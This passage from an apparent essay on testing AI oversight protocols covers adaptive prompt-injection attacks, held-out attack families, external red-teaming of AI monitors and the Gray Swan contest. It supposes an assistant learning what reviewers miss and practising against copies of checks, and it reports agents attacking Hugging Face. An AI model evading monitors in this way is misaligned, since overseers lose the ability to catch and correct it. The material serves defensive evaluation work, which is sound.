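The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute guarded against this when they attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the red team developed new attacks on randomly selected tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tried them on workplace tasks it had set aside.

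The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had set aside. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, a messaging service and banking. The red team had evidently found a general weakness in the model, which an attacker could exploit without knowing much about the agent's environment.

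This kind of weakness is worrying in an oversight protocol because an AI system might learn what a reviewer overlooks in one department and use it in another. A test whose attacks were written before the current version of the protocol existed would probably miss this.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a more recent paper, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The rise of about 20 points described earlier was for Qwen3-4B, a small model. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the rise was 11.5 points, and the average over the two was 15.8. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen from the more vulnerable cases.

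The same team also trained a defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. Adaptive testing therefore doesn't always end in near-total failure for the defence. But the designers ran these attacks on their own defence, as most of the designers in the 2020 re-test had done, and the result will be stronger evidence once someone else has tried to break it.

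### Does a generous budget condemn every defence?

A test that every defence fails may be of little help to a company that needs a protocol by next month. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They also warn that their twelve results don't rank the defences, because they followed each original paper's test set-up. Where the attacker did less well, as with GPT-5 Mini, they expect that a larger budget would have raised its success rate, so a sceptic could fairly say that no defence can pass this kind of test.

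Not every defence fails against attacks designed after it is finished. Two of the nine defences in the 2018 re-test did what their designers had claimed. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because in most of the chosen scenarios the attack could not have succeeded, however generous its budget. Such systems suit only some tasks.

The tests can also show differences between defences when the conditions match. The next table gives Nasr and colleagues' results on AgentDojo for one underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The query figure is the median number of queries needed for a first successful attack, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

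| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of search attacker | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
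| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against both MELON and PIGuard. The search attack succeeded clearly less often against PIGuard than against MELON, and its successes against PIGuard took more than twice as many queries. But the agent also completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard switched on, as the last column shows. Small differences in the table are unreliable, because each success rate comes from at most 80 scenarios, and the Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible. Still, a buyer learns more from the search column than from the fixed one.

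How large the attack budget should be depends on which resource the attacker is using. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues similarly refuse to call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Both arguments are convincing when the attacker can work in private, where nobody notices failed attempts.

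The case for designing attacks after the defence is finished is less convincing when every attempt has to go through the live protocol and the company may switch the assistant off after the first failure. The assistant would then need to practise elsewhere, such as on a copy of the checks. Designers should therefore set separate budgets for the computing an attacker can do unobserved and for the attempts the company might notice.

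The designers could avoid settling on one attack budget by publishing the catch rate after one attempt, ten attempts and a thousand. CAISI did a simple version of this with five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every task had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost all the tasks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average reached only 80%, so some tasks must have been much more resistant than others, which the single-attempt average doesn't show.

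### Feedback that real attackers may lack

Test attackers often get help that real attackers would not. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the separate filters, their search program received each filter's confidence score. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. An assistant preparing payments would probably see neither the suspicion scores nor the reviewer's notes, so a catch rate measured against attackers who had this help may be too low.

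Knowing the design helps an attacker. On MELON, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it had not been told about the defence, and 95% when it knew exactly how the defence worked. Most of its success therefore didn't depend on that knowledge, though it still got feedback from its attempts. In the 2017 re-test, an attacker who knew how the designers had trained one detector, but had no access to the detector itself, succeeded 98% of the time.

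Kerckhoffs' assumption also allows for leaks. Staff change jobs, companies publish descriptions of their safeguards, and an AI system may have been trained on those descriptions. If a protocol catches 95% of attacks while its design is secret and 60% once the attacker knows it, 35 percentage points of its performance depend on secrecy. A company might accept that, but it should know about this dependence before it decides how much to publish.

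Tests with less than full access are also worthwhile. Full-access tests had left open whether the defences they broke might still be useful against a weaker attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined this question by testing nine defences against adaptive attackers of varying strength, none with full access. Designers of an oversight protocol could similarly report the catch rate at each realistic level of access, using the same review budget throughout, and include the full-access result as an estimate of the catch rate after a leak.

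Each figure would still depend on how good the attackers were. Even Carlini and Wagner, who were specialists, needed two attempts at the randomised detector. A report should therefore also list who attacked the protocol, how long they spent and what they tried without success. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that many tests were weak partly because earlier papers had described only the attack that finally worked, so designers had little idea how to look for one themselves.

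## The case for holding back whole families of attack

Few companies can hire specialists to attack every protocol they finish. A cheaper way to test a protocol against unfamiliar attacks is to withhold part of the existing attack set from the designers until they finish. The test's value depends on how the company divides the set.

### Why a random split is too easy

If the company hides a random selection of attacks, the designers will already have seen every idea in the hidden set many times. The red team's 200 attacks on the payment assistant come from five families of forty. With 50 hidden at random and the other 150 given to the designers to tune on, the designers get about thirty attacks from each family, and the hidden set contains about ten from each.

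The problem is worse if the attacks include near-copies. Suppose the red team had only forty distinct ideas and wrote each one in five versions, changing the supplier and the amount. For any hidden attack, there is then a 99.7% chance that at least one of the other four versions is in the tuning set.

Published collections of attacks have this problem too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack. In one family, the released attacks shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the characters added to it. A detector trained on half of them could do well on the other half simply by recognising the request. The researchers therefore built a version with 850 different requests and removed duplicates from all their data. But all 850 attacks still use the same construction, so a random split would still test a detector on a construction it had seen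 in training.

### Locking families away

To find out how a protocol copes with an unfamiliar idea, the company has to hide every attack that uses the idea. It could proceed as follows:

1. Someone other than the designers sorts the attacks into families before anybody sees a test result.
2. That person picks some families by lot and locks them away, including their names and descriptions.
3. The designers tune the protocol on the remaining families and finish it, down to the reviewer's checklist and the suspicion score that triggers a review.
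4. The company runs the finished protocol once, at a fixed review budget, on the locked families and on new attacks from the known families.
5. It reports the two catch rates separately, with a figure for each family.

The names of the held-back families need to stay secret because a designer who hears "duplicate invoices" hardly needs to see the examples to prepare for them. One track of *ESDD 2026* (2025), a challenge in detecting fake environmental sounds, likewise keeps secret which kinds of method generated the test sounds until the challenge is over.

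Testing on new attacks from known families helps to explain a poor result. Suppose the protocol catches 95% of the attacks the designers tuned it on, 91% of new attacks from the same families and 60% of attacks from the locked families. Memorising particular attacks accounts for only four points of the 35-point drop. The other 31 come from the change of family, though some of that may be because the locked families are harder. The company can check this by running the untuned protocol on them.

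### Leave-one-family-out testing

With only four or five families, holding back two deprives the designers of a lot of material, and the result depends heavily on which two. Leave-one-family-out testing holds out each family in turn. The tester trains a detector on all the other families, tests it on the missing one, and then repeats this with a new detector for each remaining family.

In this invented example, the company has attacks from four families and trains its scoring program five times, once on all four and once with each family left out. It sets each version to flag the same share of honest payments, then tests it on new attacks.

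| Family | Catch rate when trained on all four | Catch rate when this family is left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments | 94% | 78% | 16 points |
| Inflated invoices | 93% | 81% | 12 points |
| Duplicate invoices | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| Invented suppliers | 89% | 41% | 48 points |
| Average | 93% | 72% | 21 points |

Each row compares two versions of the program on the same family, so the loss can't be due to one family being harder than another. The loss measures how much the program depends on having seen examples of that family. More than half of the total loss comes from invented suppliers, where training on the other three families evidently helps very little.

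Holding back whole families requires enough attacks in each family. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the method to jailbreak detectors but could use only five types of jailbreak, because the others had too few examples. Repeating the training also helps, since a good result from a single run may be due to chance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) left out each of ten sources of jailbreaks in turn and repeated every test with five random seeds, for a total of 50 runs.

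Leave-one-family-out testing has two limits for oversight protocols. It evaluates a method of building detectors, but the company will probably deploy a detector trained on all four families, which nobody has tested on an unseen family. It also works only for parts of the protocol that the company can reset. The company can retrain a program to remove a family's influence, but it can't make a designer forget having read about invented suppliers, so it would need new designers for each round to test handwritten rules or a reviewer's checklist this way.

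### The 1998 DARPA evaluation

One of the most thorough tests with unseen attacks dates from 1998, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems, programs that watch computers and networks for break-ins. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes how the laboratory built a closed network that imitated a small Air Force base, with software playing the part of hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers. The laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. (The paper's abstract and summary give 38, but one passage says 32.) Each attack took between a week and a month to develop.

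Six research groups received seven weeks of training data in which the laboratory had labelled every attack, and they tuned their systems on it. They then received two weeks of unlabelled data containing 120 attacks and reported what their systems detected, without knowing what types to expect. Some types appeared only in these two weeks, including four that the laboratory had devised for the evaluation.

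Lippmann and colleagues averaged the detection rates of the two best systems in each of four categories, at ten false alarms a day. These systems caught 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in the training data. Their results on new types varied by category.

| Category | Attacker's aim | Attacks in the test data | Catch rate on new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Disrupt a machine or service | 43 | Below 25% |
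| Remote to local | Get into a machine without an account on it | 22 | Below 25% |
| User to root | Turn an ordinary account into full control | 38 | Not significantly different from old types |
| Probe | Scan the network for weaknesses | 17 | Not significantly different from old types |

According to the abstract, the best systems missed "roughly half" of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, which sounds much better than catching under a quarter. The two figures probably measure different things. The abstract's figure may be based on types of attack, since nine of the fifteen new types completely evaded all of the top three systems, while the lower figure is based on individual attacks.

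The systems handled new probes because these used the same network services as the old ones. They handled new user-to-root attacks because these left traces in the traffic similar to those of the old ones, even though they exploited different flaws. New attacks in the other two categories often used services or mechanisms that had not appeared in the training attacks.

A single overall score would have hidden most of this. The best general-purpose system caught about 75% of the 120 attacks, including almost all the old ones, with fewer than two false alarms a day, but it missed many of the new ones. Its rules were handwritten, while the runner-up had learned its rules from data. Lippmann and colleagues concluded that neither approach could detect new attacks with high accuracy.

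One system used the training data only to learn what normal activity looked like, so it had no attack examples to overfit to. It caught all 22 user-to-root attacks on one kind of machine, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. But other systems also handled new attacks in this category well, so the result doesn't show that the approach would have worked on more difficult attacks.

### The 1999 round and its critics

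The laboratory designed the next round mainly to measure performance on new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) covers 18 systems from eight sites and more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Only one of the three weeks of training data contained any attacks. That week included a selection of the previous year's attacks (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*) and examples of only a few of the new ones (Lippmann and colleagues, 2000).

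The best system in each category caught on average 72% of old, undisguised attacks and 19% of new ones. Ten of the 58 attack types escaped every system. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted only the attacks each system's makers had said it was designed to detect.

Unfamiliar attacks may not explain the whole 53-point difference. The 1999 round added machines running Windows NT, and Lippmann and colleagues attribute many of the misses there to the groups' inexperience with that system's records.

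McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), criticized the evaluations because the laboratory had published no evidence that its artificial traffic would cause false alarms at a realistic rate. He also thought the mix of attacks was unrealistic. Probes made up only 64 of the 311 attacks in his count for 1998, although they were by far the most common kind in practice, so the overall catch rate was a poor measure of performance in the field.

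Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found signs of artefacts of the simulation that could let a detector pick out some new attacks with unrealistically few false alarms. When they mixed real traffic into the simulation, the five detectors they tried caught fewer attacks, but caught them for more plausible reasons.

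These criticisms make the absolute catch rates doubtful. The gap between old and new attacks is harder to dismiss, since artefacts of the kind Mahoney and Chan describe would make new attacks easier to catch. Lippmann and colleagues also traced misses to specific causes, such as an unmonitored service or an overly narrow rule, and those causes don't depend on how realistic the background traffic was.

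### Fake speech

A current example is ASVspoof, a series of challenges in detecting synthetic or altered voices. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, which 53 teams entered. The organisers divided the spoofing methods into three non-overlapping sets. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) gives the breakdown of methods by kind.

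| Part of the data | Spoofing methods | Kinds of method |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | Text-to-speech |
| Development | 8 | Five text-to-speech, three voice conversion |
| Final evaluation | 16 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion and adversarial attacks |

The final evaluation therefore contains no known methods, so it can't provide separate error rates for known and unseen ones. Wang and colleagues report that many entries performed well but that performance got worse when neural networks had compressed the recordings and under adversarial attacks, which alter the speech specifically to mislead the detector, the speaker-recognition system or both. Adversarial attacks are the only kind with no example in the training or development data, so the drop under them fits the pattern of the DARPA results. But the challenge results don't show how much of that drop came from the attacks being new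 and how much from their being designed to mislead these systems.

The first edition, in 2015, did allow a direct comparison. Its test data contained five known and five unknown methods, according to *t-DCF* (2018). *Using Deep Learning for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on Speech Signals* (2015) reports that one team's systems did very well on the known methods and clearly worse on the unknown ones, although the team's proposed method had an error rate near 1% on three of the five unknown methods. The other two must therefore account for most of the drop.

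The team's results on the development data were close to its results on known methods in the final test. If the organisers had used only new recordings made by known methods, the team would have seen no sign of a problem.

ASVspoof 5 also had to deal with leaks. Many entrants now start from a large speech model trained by someone else, possibly on the same recordings that the organisers used to make the fakes. The organisers therefore ran one competition restricted to their own training data and another that allowed outside models, provided those models had not been trained on speakers or recordings from the final evaluation. A company that uses a language model as a checker has a similar problem. The model's training data may include descriptions of a locked family, and the company usually cannot check.

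The organisers' main measure for fake-speech detectors uses whichever alarm threshold works best on the test data, so it shows what a detector could achieve with ideal settings. A supplementary measure, which uses a threshold fixed in advance, is the better model for an oversight protocol because the company has to choose its threshold before any attack happens.

### Who decides what counts as a family?

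All these results depend on how researchers sort attacks into families, and they sort them differently. *Beyond AUROC* has twelve families of jailbreak, while *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) has five categories. Three of the twelve families use the same persuasion technique, with a different model writing the text in each. A tester who held out one of the three and let the designers tune on the other two would gain little over a random split.

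This makes very good results hard to interpret. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a defence against attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. In a leave-one-family-out test with four families, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family and raised no false alarms. It may have learned something general, or the missing family may have resembled the other three, since each family is the output of one tool or paper and different tools can produce similar attacks. Running the same test on a crude detector, such as a list of suspicious words, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the crude detector also scored close to 100%, the families would be too alike for the test to show much about generalisation.

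McHugh had a related complaint about the DARPA categories, which sort attacks by the attacker's aim. Denial-of-service attacks share an aim, but he pointed out that they have "almost nothing in common" from a detector's position. He suggested alternatives, such as sorting attacks by the part of the network protocol they use, which would show what a detector has to examine to catch them.

For the payment protocol, the equivalent would be to sort attacks by the evidence available to the checkers, such as a changed bank account, an amount that doesn't match the order or a missing delivery record. The company could also sort the attacks in two ways, run the test with each and publish the worse result. Families can be too broad as well. If every attack that involves a false invoice counts as one family, holding it back leaves the designers almost nothing to work with, and a poor score is weak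 evidence about the protocol they could have built.

### A locked family works only once

Once the designers have seen how the protocol did on a locked family, that family can no longer provide a clean test. They learn something even from a bare score, and repeated use also raises statistical questions. A company that locks away two of its five families can therefore run at most two clean tests, and only if it opens them one at a time.

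Once a held-out set of attacks is published, developers can train on it, so it no longer works as a held-out set. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Documentation* lists every attack in the 1999 test data, so the attacks that defeated those 18 systems are now ordinary training material. That is useful to researchers, but a good score on them today is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The ASVspoof organisers avoid this problem by preparing new data for each edition, which takes a large international group of contributors.

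If the test shows that the protocol catches only 41% of the invented suppliers, deploying it unrepaired would be foolish, but the company may then have no locked families left to test the repaired version.

### A held-out average is not a worst case

In the hypothetical example, the average catch rate for a missing family was 72%, but an informed attacker would choose invented suppliers and face a catch rate of 41%. Even 41% may be too optimistic, because it is the lowest rate among only the four families that the red team thought of.

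A result from one or two locked families also depends heavily on which families are chosen. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards with two families of automated jailbreak. Against a filter, the first family succeeded in 3% of attempts and the second in 19%. Against an added instruction encouraging the model to refuse, the first succeeded in 75% and the second in 7%. A tester using only the first family would therefore have ranked the filter above the instruction, and one using only the second would have reversed that ranking. The comparison between families is rough because the first had a median of 720 tries at each harmful request and the second had 24, but the second still did better against the filter.

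For this kind of question, the sample size is the number of families, however many attacks each one contains. Suppose a protocol passes on every locked family, and suppose, generously, that the company drew those families at random from all the ones an attacker might use. If it passed on k families, the share of families on which it would fail could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

at 95% confidence. With four families that is 53%, and with ten it is 26%. The company would need 59 families to bring it below 5%. In practice the draw isn't random either, because the locked families can include only attacks that somebody on the red team has already imagined.

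## The case for attacks written by a separate team

If a protocol's designers also come up with the attack families a company holds out, those families will probably omit whatever the designers forgot to defend against. Any new attacks they write after finishing the protocol will probably have the same gaps. A separate team may be no better at attacking, but it is likely to forget different things.

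### What designers overlook in their own protocol

In the seven-family payment example, the tuned protocol catches 95% of the attacks in each of the five families the designers thought of, but only 50% of family F and 65% of family G. Testing more attacks from the designers' own list would leave the reported worst case at 95%.

Now suppose an outside team thinks of five of the seven families, the same number as the designers, with any five equally likely. There is a 71% chance that the team thinks of F and reports the true worst case of 50%. There is a 24% chance that it misses F but thinks of G, and reports 65%. There is only a 5% chance that it thinks of exactly the designers' five and reports 95%.

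Designers who write attacks on their own protocols miss the same things in attack and defense because they bring the same assumptions to both. A designer who assumes the company's supplier list is accurate won't write a check on it or think of an attack that exploits it.

Designers who attack their own protocol also have a reason to stop early. When their attacks fail, they can release the protocol, but a successful attack means more weeks of work. They can easily read a failed attack as a sign that the protocol works. Someone who wants to break the protocol is more likely to ask what was wrong with the attack, as Carlini and Wagner did when their first attempt on the randomised detector largely failed.

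The 2020 re-test of thirteen image defences comes closest to a direct comparison of designers' and outsiders' attacks, because nearly all the designers had already attacked their own defences. The designers knew those defences in full, so lack of knowledge can't explain why they missed the weaknesses that outsiders then found. But the outsiders were among the most experienced attackers in the field, so the re-test doesn't separate the effects of independence and skill.

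### Independence and knowledge are different things

A tester's independence doesn't determine how much they know about the system, though people often assume that an independent tester knows only what the public knows. An outside firm can have the complete source code, while a clerk in another department of the same company may never have heard of the scoring program.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents during three weeks in July and August 2026. One researcher was from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the other was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitor's exact instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers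 and engineers.

Some claims can only be checked with deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR (2026) argued in June that developers need to make sure their models aren't simply getting better at evading monitoring, and that ordinary pre-release tests can't confirm this because they don't provide that access.

However, a design document describes the threats that the designers had in mind, and a team that reads it first may end up with the same list. The company could ask the team to write down its attack ideas before opening the documents, and then to develop attacks with full knowledge of the design. This takes a few days and preserves the ideas the outsiders would have had on their own.

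An outside body can also be independent and knowledgeable without writing any attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of assessment. Confirmatory assessments examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, while robustness assessments apply independent methods. A confirmatory reviewer might notice that the designers left out a family of attacks, but someone still has to write attacks from that family to find out whether they work.

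Rival developers are another possible source of attackers. In August 2025, OpenAI described an exercise in which it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Neither is likely to have tuned its models on the other's internal tests, which is an advantage, although both hire from much the same pool of researchers.

### Who pays, who sees the attacks and who publishes

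A team that depends on the developer for money may look less hard for problems. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's general terms do include compensation for outside assessors, as money or cheaper computing. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI says that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. That removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but a paid team may still want to be hired again, and an unpaid team may worry about losing access if the developer decides who gets it next time.

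The protocol's designers should not see the attacks until the score is final, because otherwise they can tune the protocol to them. The protocol also has to stay fixed until then, which is difficult when the system is in daily use. The METR and Redwood exercise covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July and left out changes then in progress. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI later told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The findings therefore apply to a version that no longer exists, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of its replacement.

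Control over publication can matter as much as control over the test. Three recent arrangements at OpenAI differ on this point:

| Work | What outsiders published or will publish | OpenAI's power to redact |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | A report on the incident | METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions |
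| METR and Redwood's review of monitoring, July and August 2026 | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed |
| Apollo Research's assessment, agreed in November 2026 | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

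The statement in the first row appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's report. The Straits Times gives the terms in the second row. The terms in the third row come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and are quoted in thezvi's blog post on the November agreements, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is also allowed to explain how any redaction affects its conclusions, which is the most useful of these safeguards for readers who can't see the redacted text.

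Some secrecy is reasonable. METR accepts that developers should be able to check a report for confidential material, and a full account of how to get past a monitor would help attackers. But the developer can keep the attacks private and still let the team publish the catch rate, the version tested, the hours spent and the number of attacks tried. The developer and the team should agree to publish these details before they know the result. Otherwise, a developer could repeat the selection error by commissioning five reviews and releasing only the most favorable.

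### A competition with 464 attackers

A public contest brings in far more outsiders than a consultancy could. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and analysed the results with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. Entrants used prompt injection, for example through an email or a web page, to try to hijack agents running on 13 leading AI models of the time in 41 simulated scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it, so the contest also tested whether a user who reads only that message would notice.

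In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 understates the risk. The roughly sixty successful attacks covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%, and entrants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate is also low partly because the organisers counted beginners' attempts and experiments that entrants never submitted for judging. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a sample of successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again, so an attacker who already has a working attack has much better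 odds than 1 in 200.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because entrants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while real attackers would usually have to guess. They are right that entrants knew more, but their reasoning doesn't account for attackers who are more skilled than the average entrant or who reuse what has worked.

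Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so another week would probably have produced more. However, many of them may have been variations on one idea, so the constant rate doesn't show that attackers kept finding new weaknesses.

The attackers were independent of the developers, but the test as a whole was less so. Developers helped sponsor the contest and design the scenarios, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. However, the organisers hid the models' names and gave each entrant different labels for them, which made it hard for entrants to spare or target a particular company.

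They also divided up the data afterwards, so that the attacks could be useful without becoming public:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| The public | The test environments, and 95 successful attacks on the open-weight model Qwen that worked on no closed model |
| Each participating developer | The attacks on its own models and on open-weight models |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | All the data |

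According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the centre will use the contest data to improve its own measurements. No developer has received the attacks on its rivals' closed models, but the two government institutes have them and could use them as held-out attacks. Some will share an idea with attacks the developer has already seen, so the institutes would need to sort them by family first.

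Attacks developed against a weaker system would make a poor test of a stronger one. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. If oversight protocols behave the same way, a company that tests a strong protocol with attacks that outsiders wrote against a weak one could get an excellent score and learn almost nothing from it. The separate team therefore has to write its attacks against the protocol that the company means to use.

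### Six years of attacks on new cryptography

Cryptographers have relied on public attack by strangers for much longer. In 2017 NIST collected designs for encryption and digital signatures intended to withstand quantum computers. The designers published their work, and anyone could try to break it. Outsiders therefore had essentially the same information as the designers, who were specialists with strong reason to find the flaws first.

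Some designs lasted only days. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that outsiders had attacked 8 of the 69 submissions by the end of 2017. Some of the eight were merely less secure than claimed, while others failed completely.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein later reported that 48% of the 69 submissions had been broken by November 2023, including 25% of those that had survived the first round (Bernstein, 2023). These percentages work out to about 33 submissions, with 21 broken during the first round, which ended in January 2019, and 12 afterwards. Bernstein counts a submission as broken if its smallest version is known to be easier to break than AES-128, a widely used encryption standard. Some designs that fail this strict test may have larger versions that are still secure.

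Among the submissions that NIST selected to go forward, 36% were broken by the same date, a worse record than that of all the first-round survivors. NIST may have chosen badly, but attackers also had more reason to study designs that were still in the running. A design that was dropped may look unbroken because people stopped trying, so the count of known failures partly measures attention. (Bernstein was himself a competitor and has often criticised NIST's decisions, but anyone can check a published attack.)

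An oversight protocol will rarely get anything close to this much scrutiny. Cryptographic designs are short and precisely defined, and breaking one can make an academic's reputation. Breaking a payment company's reviewer checklist brings no such reward, and the company may not want to publish the checklist. The competition is good evidence that experts miss serious flaws in their own work, but it is weak evidence of how many of those flaws a small hired team would find in a month.

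### Too little time and access

Most outside reviews are short. METR and Redwood's review took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks if both worked full time. METR's earlier investigation took three people a total of six days on site. Outsiders first need to understand a system that its designers may have spent years on, so a review that finds nothing may have ended too soon.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf, shows how much the extra time can matter. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities, at first judged them useless to an attacker, and discovered only after further analysis that they were serious. If the team had stopped at its first judgement, it could have reported in good faith that both flaws were minor.

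Developers have begun to offer longer visits. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo puts six people inside the company for four months, which could come to about 100 person-weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promises its four outside assessors resources including source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". Critics say this falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

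Access can also be a security risk, since a visitor might carry secrets to a competitor. During the METR and Redwood review, OpenAI escorted the reviewers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. A company could take the same precautions with the payment protocol and still let outsiders read everything.

A company can also measure how far to trust a clean report from a particular team by running a blind audit, in which one group plants a flaw and another looks for it without knowing what it is. For instance, someone could switch off the duplicate-invoice check in a test copy of the payment protocol and ask the outside team to find the flaw. If the team finds only one of five planted flaws in two weeks, its failure to find a real one is very weak evidence that none exists.

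Finding all five planted flaws is more reassuring, but with so few, the team's true chance of finding a similar flaw could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones, because somebody at the company had to think of each planted flaw. The company can still learn from the test by giving one team the full documentation and another team none. If the teams are equally skilled and only the first finds the planted flaws, that is a strong argument for giving later reviewers the documents.

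### Teams that think alike

Hiring a second outside team helps only if it thinks differently from the first. In the seven-family example, a team that draws five families at random has a 29% chance of missing F, the weakest point. For two teams drawing independently, the chance that both miss it is 8%. If both teams trained in the same place and think of the same five families, the chance stays at 29%.

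Few organisations do this work for AI systems, so the overlap could be large. METR published reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report on 20 October and 5 November 2026, and the review of OpenAI's monitoring came out between those dates. A kind of attack that METR's staff tend to overlook could go unnoticed at both companies. Automated attackers don't solve this if every team builds them on the same language model.

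The Gray Swan contest suggests how much one unusual person can add. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these groups were each the work of a single entrant. One of those people found an approach that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the organisers might not have learned of it, though another of the 464 entrants might have found it later, once the obvious ideas ran out.

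A company choosing a second team should therefore value a different background more than similar credentials. CAISI's team for ChatGPT Agent combined specialists in ordinary computer security with specialists in AI agents, and the serious finding depended on both kinds of knowledge. For the payment protocol, a former fraud investigator and someone who has spent ten years processing invoices might find more than a third AI security researcher, even if both needed help writing the attack program.

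## The case for repeated rounds of attack and repair

A company will usually change its protocol as soon as it reads a separate team's report. It may also move the payment assistant to a new model that is capable of new attacks. Some developers and government testers therefore treat safety as a process. In each round somebody attacks the protocol in new ways and the designers repair what failed, and the rounds continue after release. (Recurring competitions such as ASVspoof, with new attacks in each edition, are a public version of this.)

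### The double oracle method

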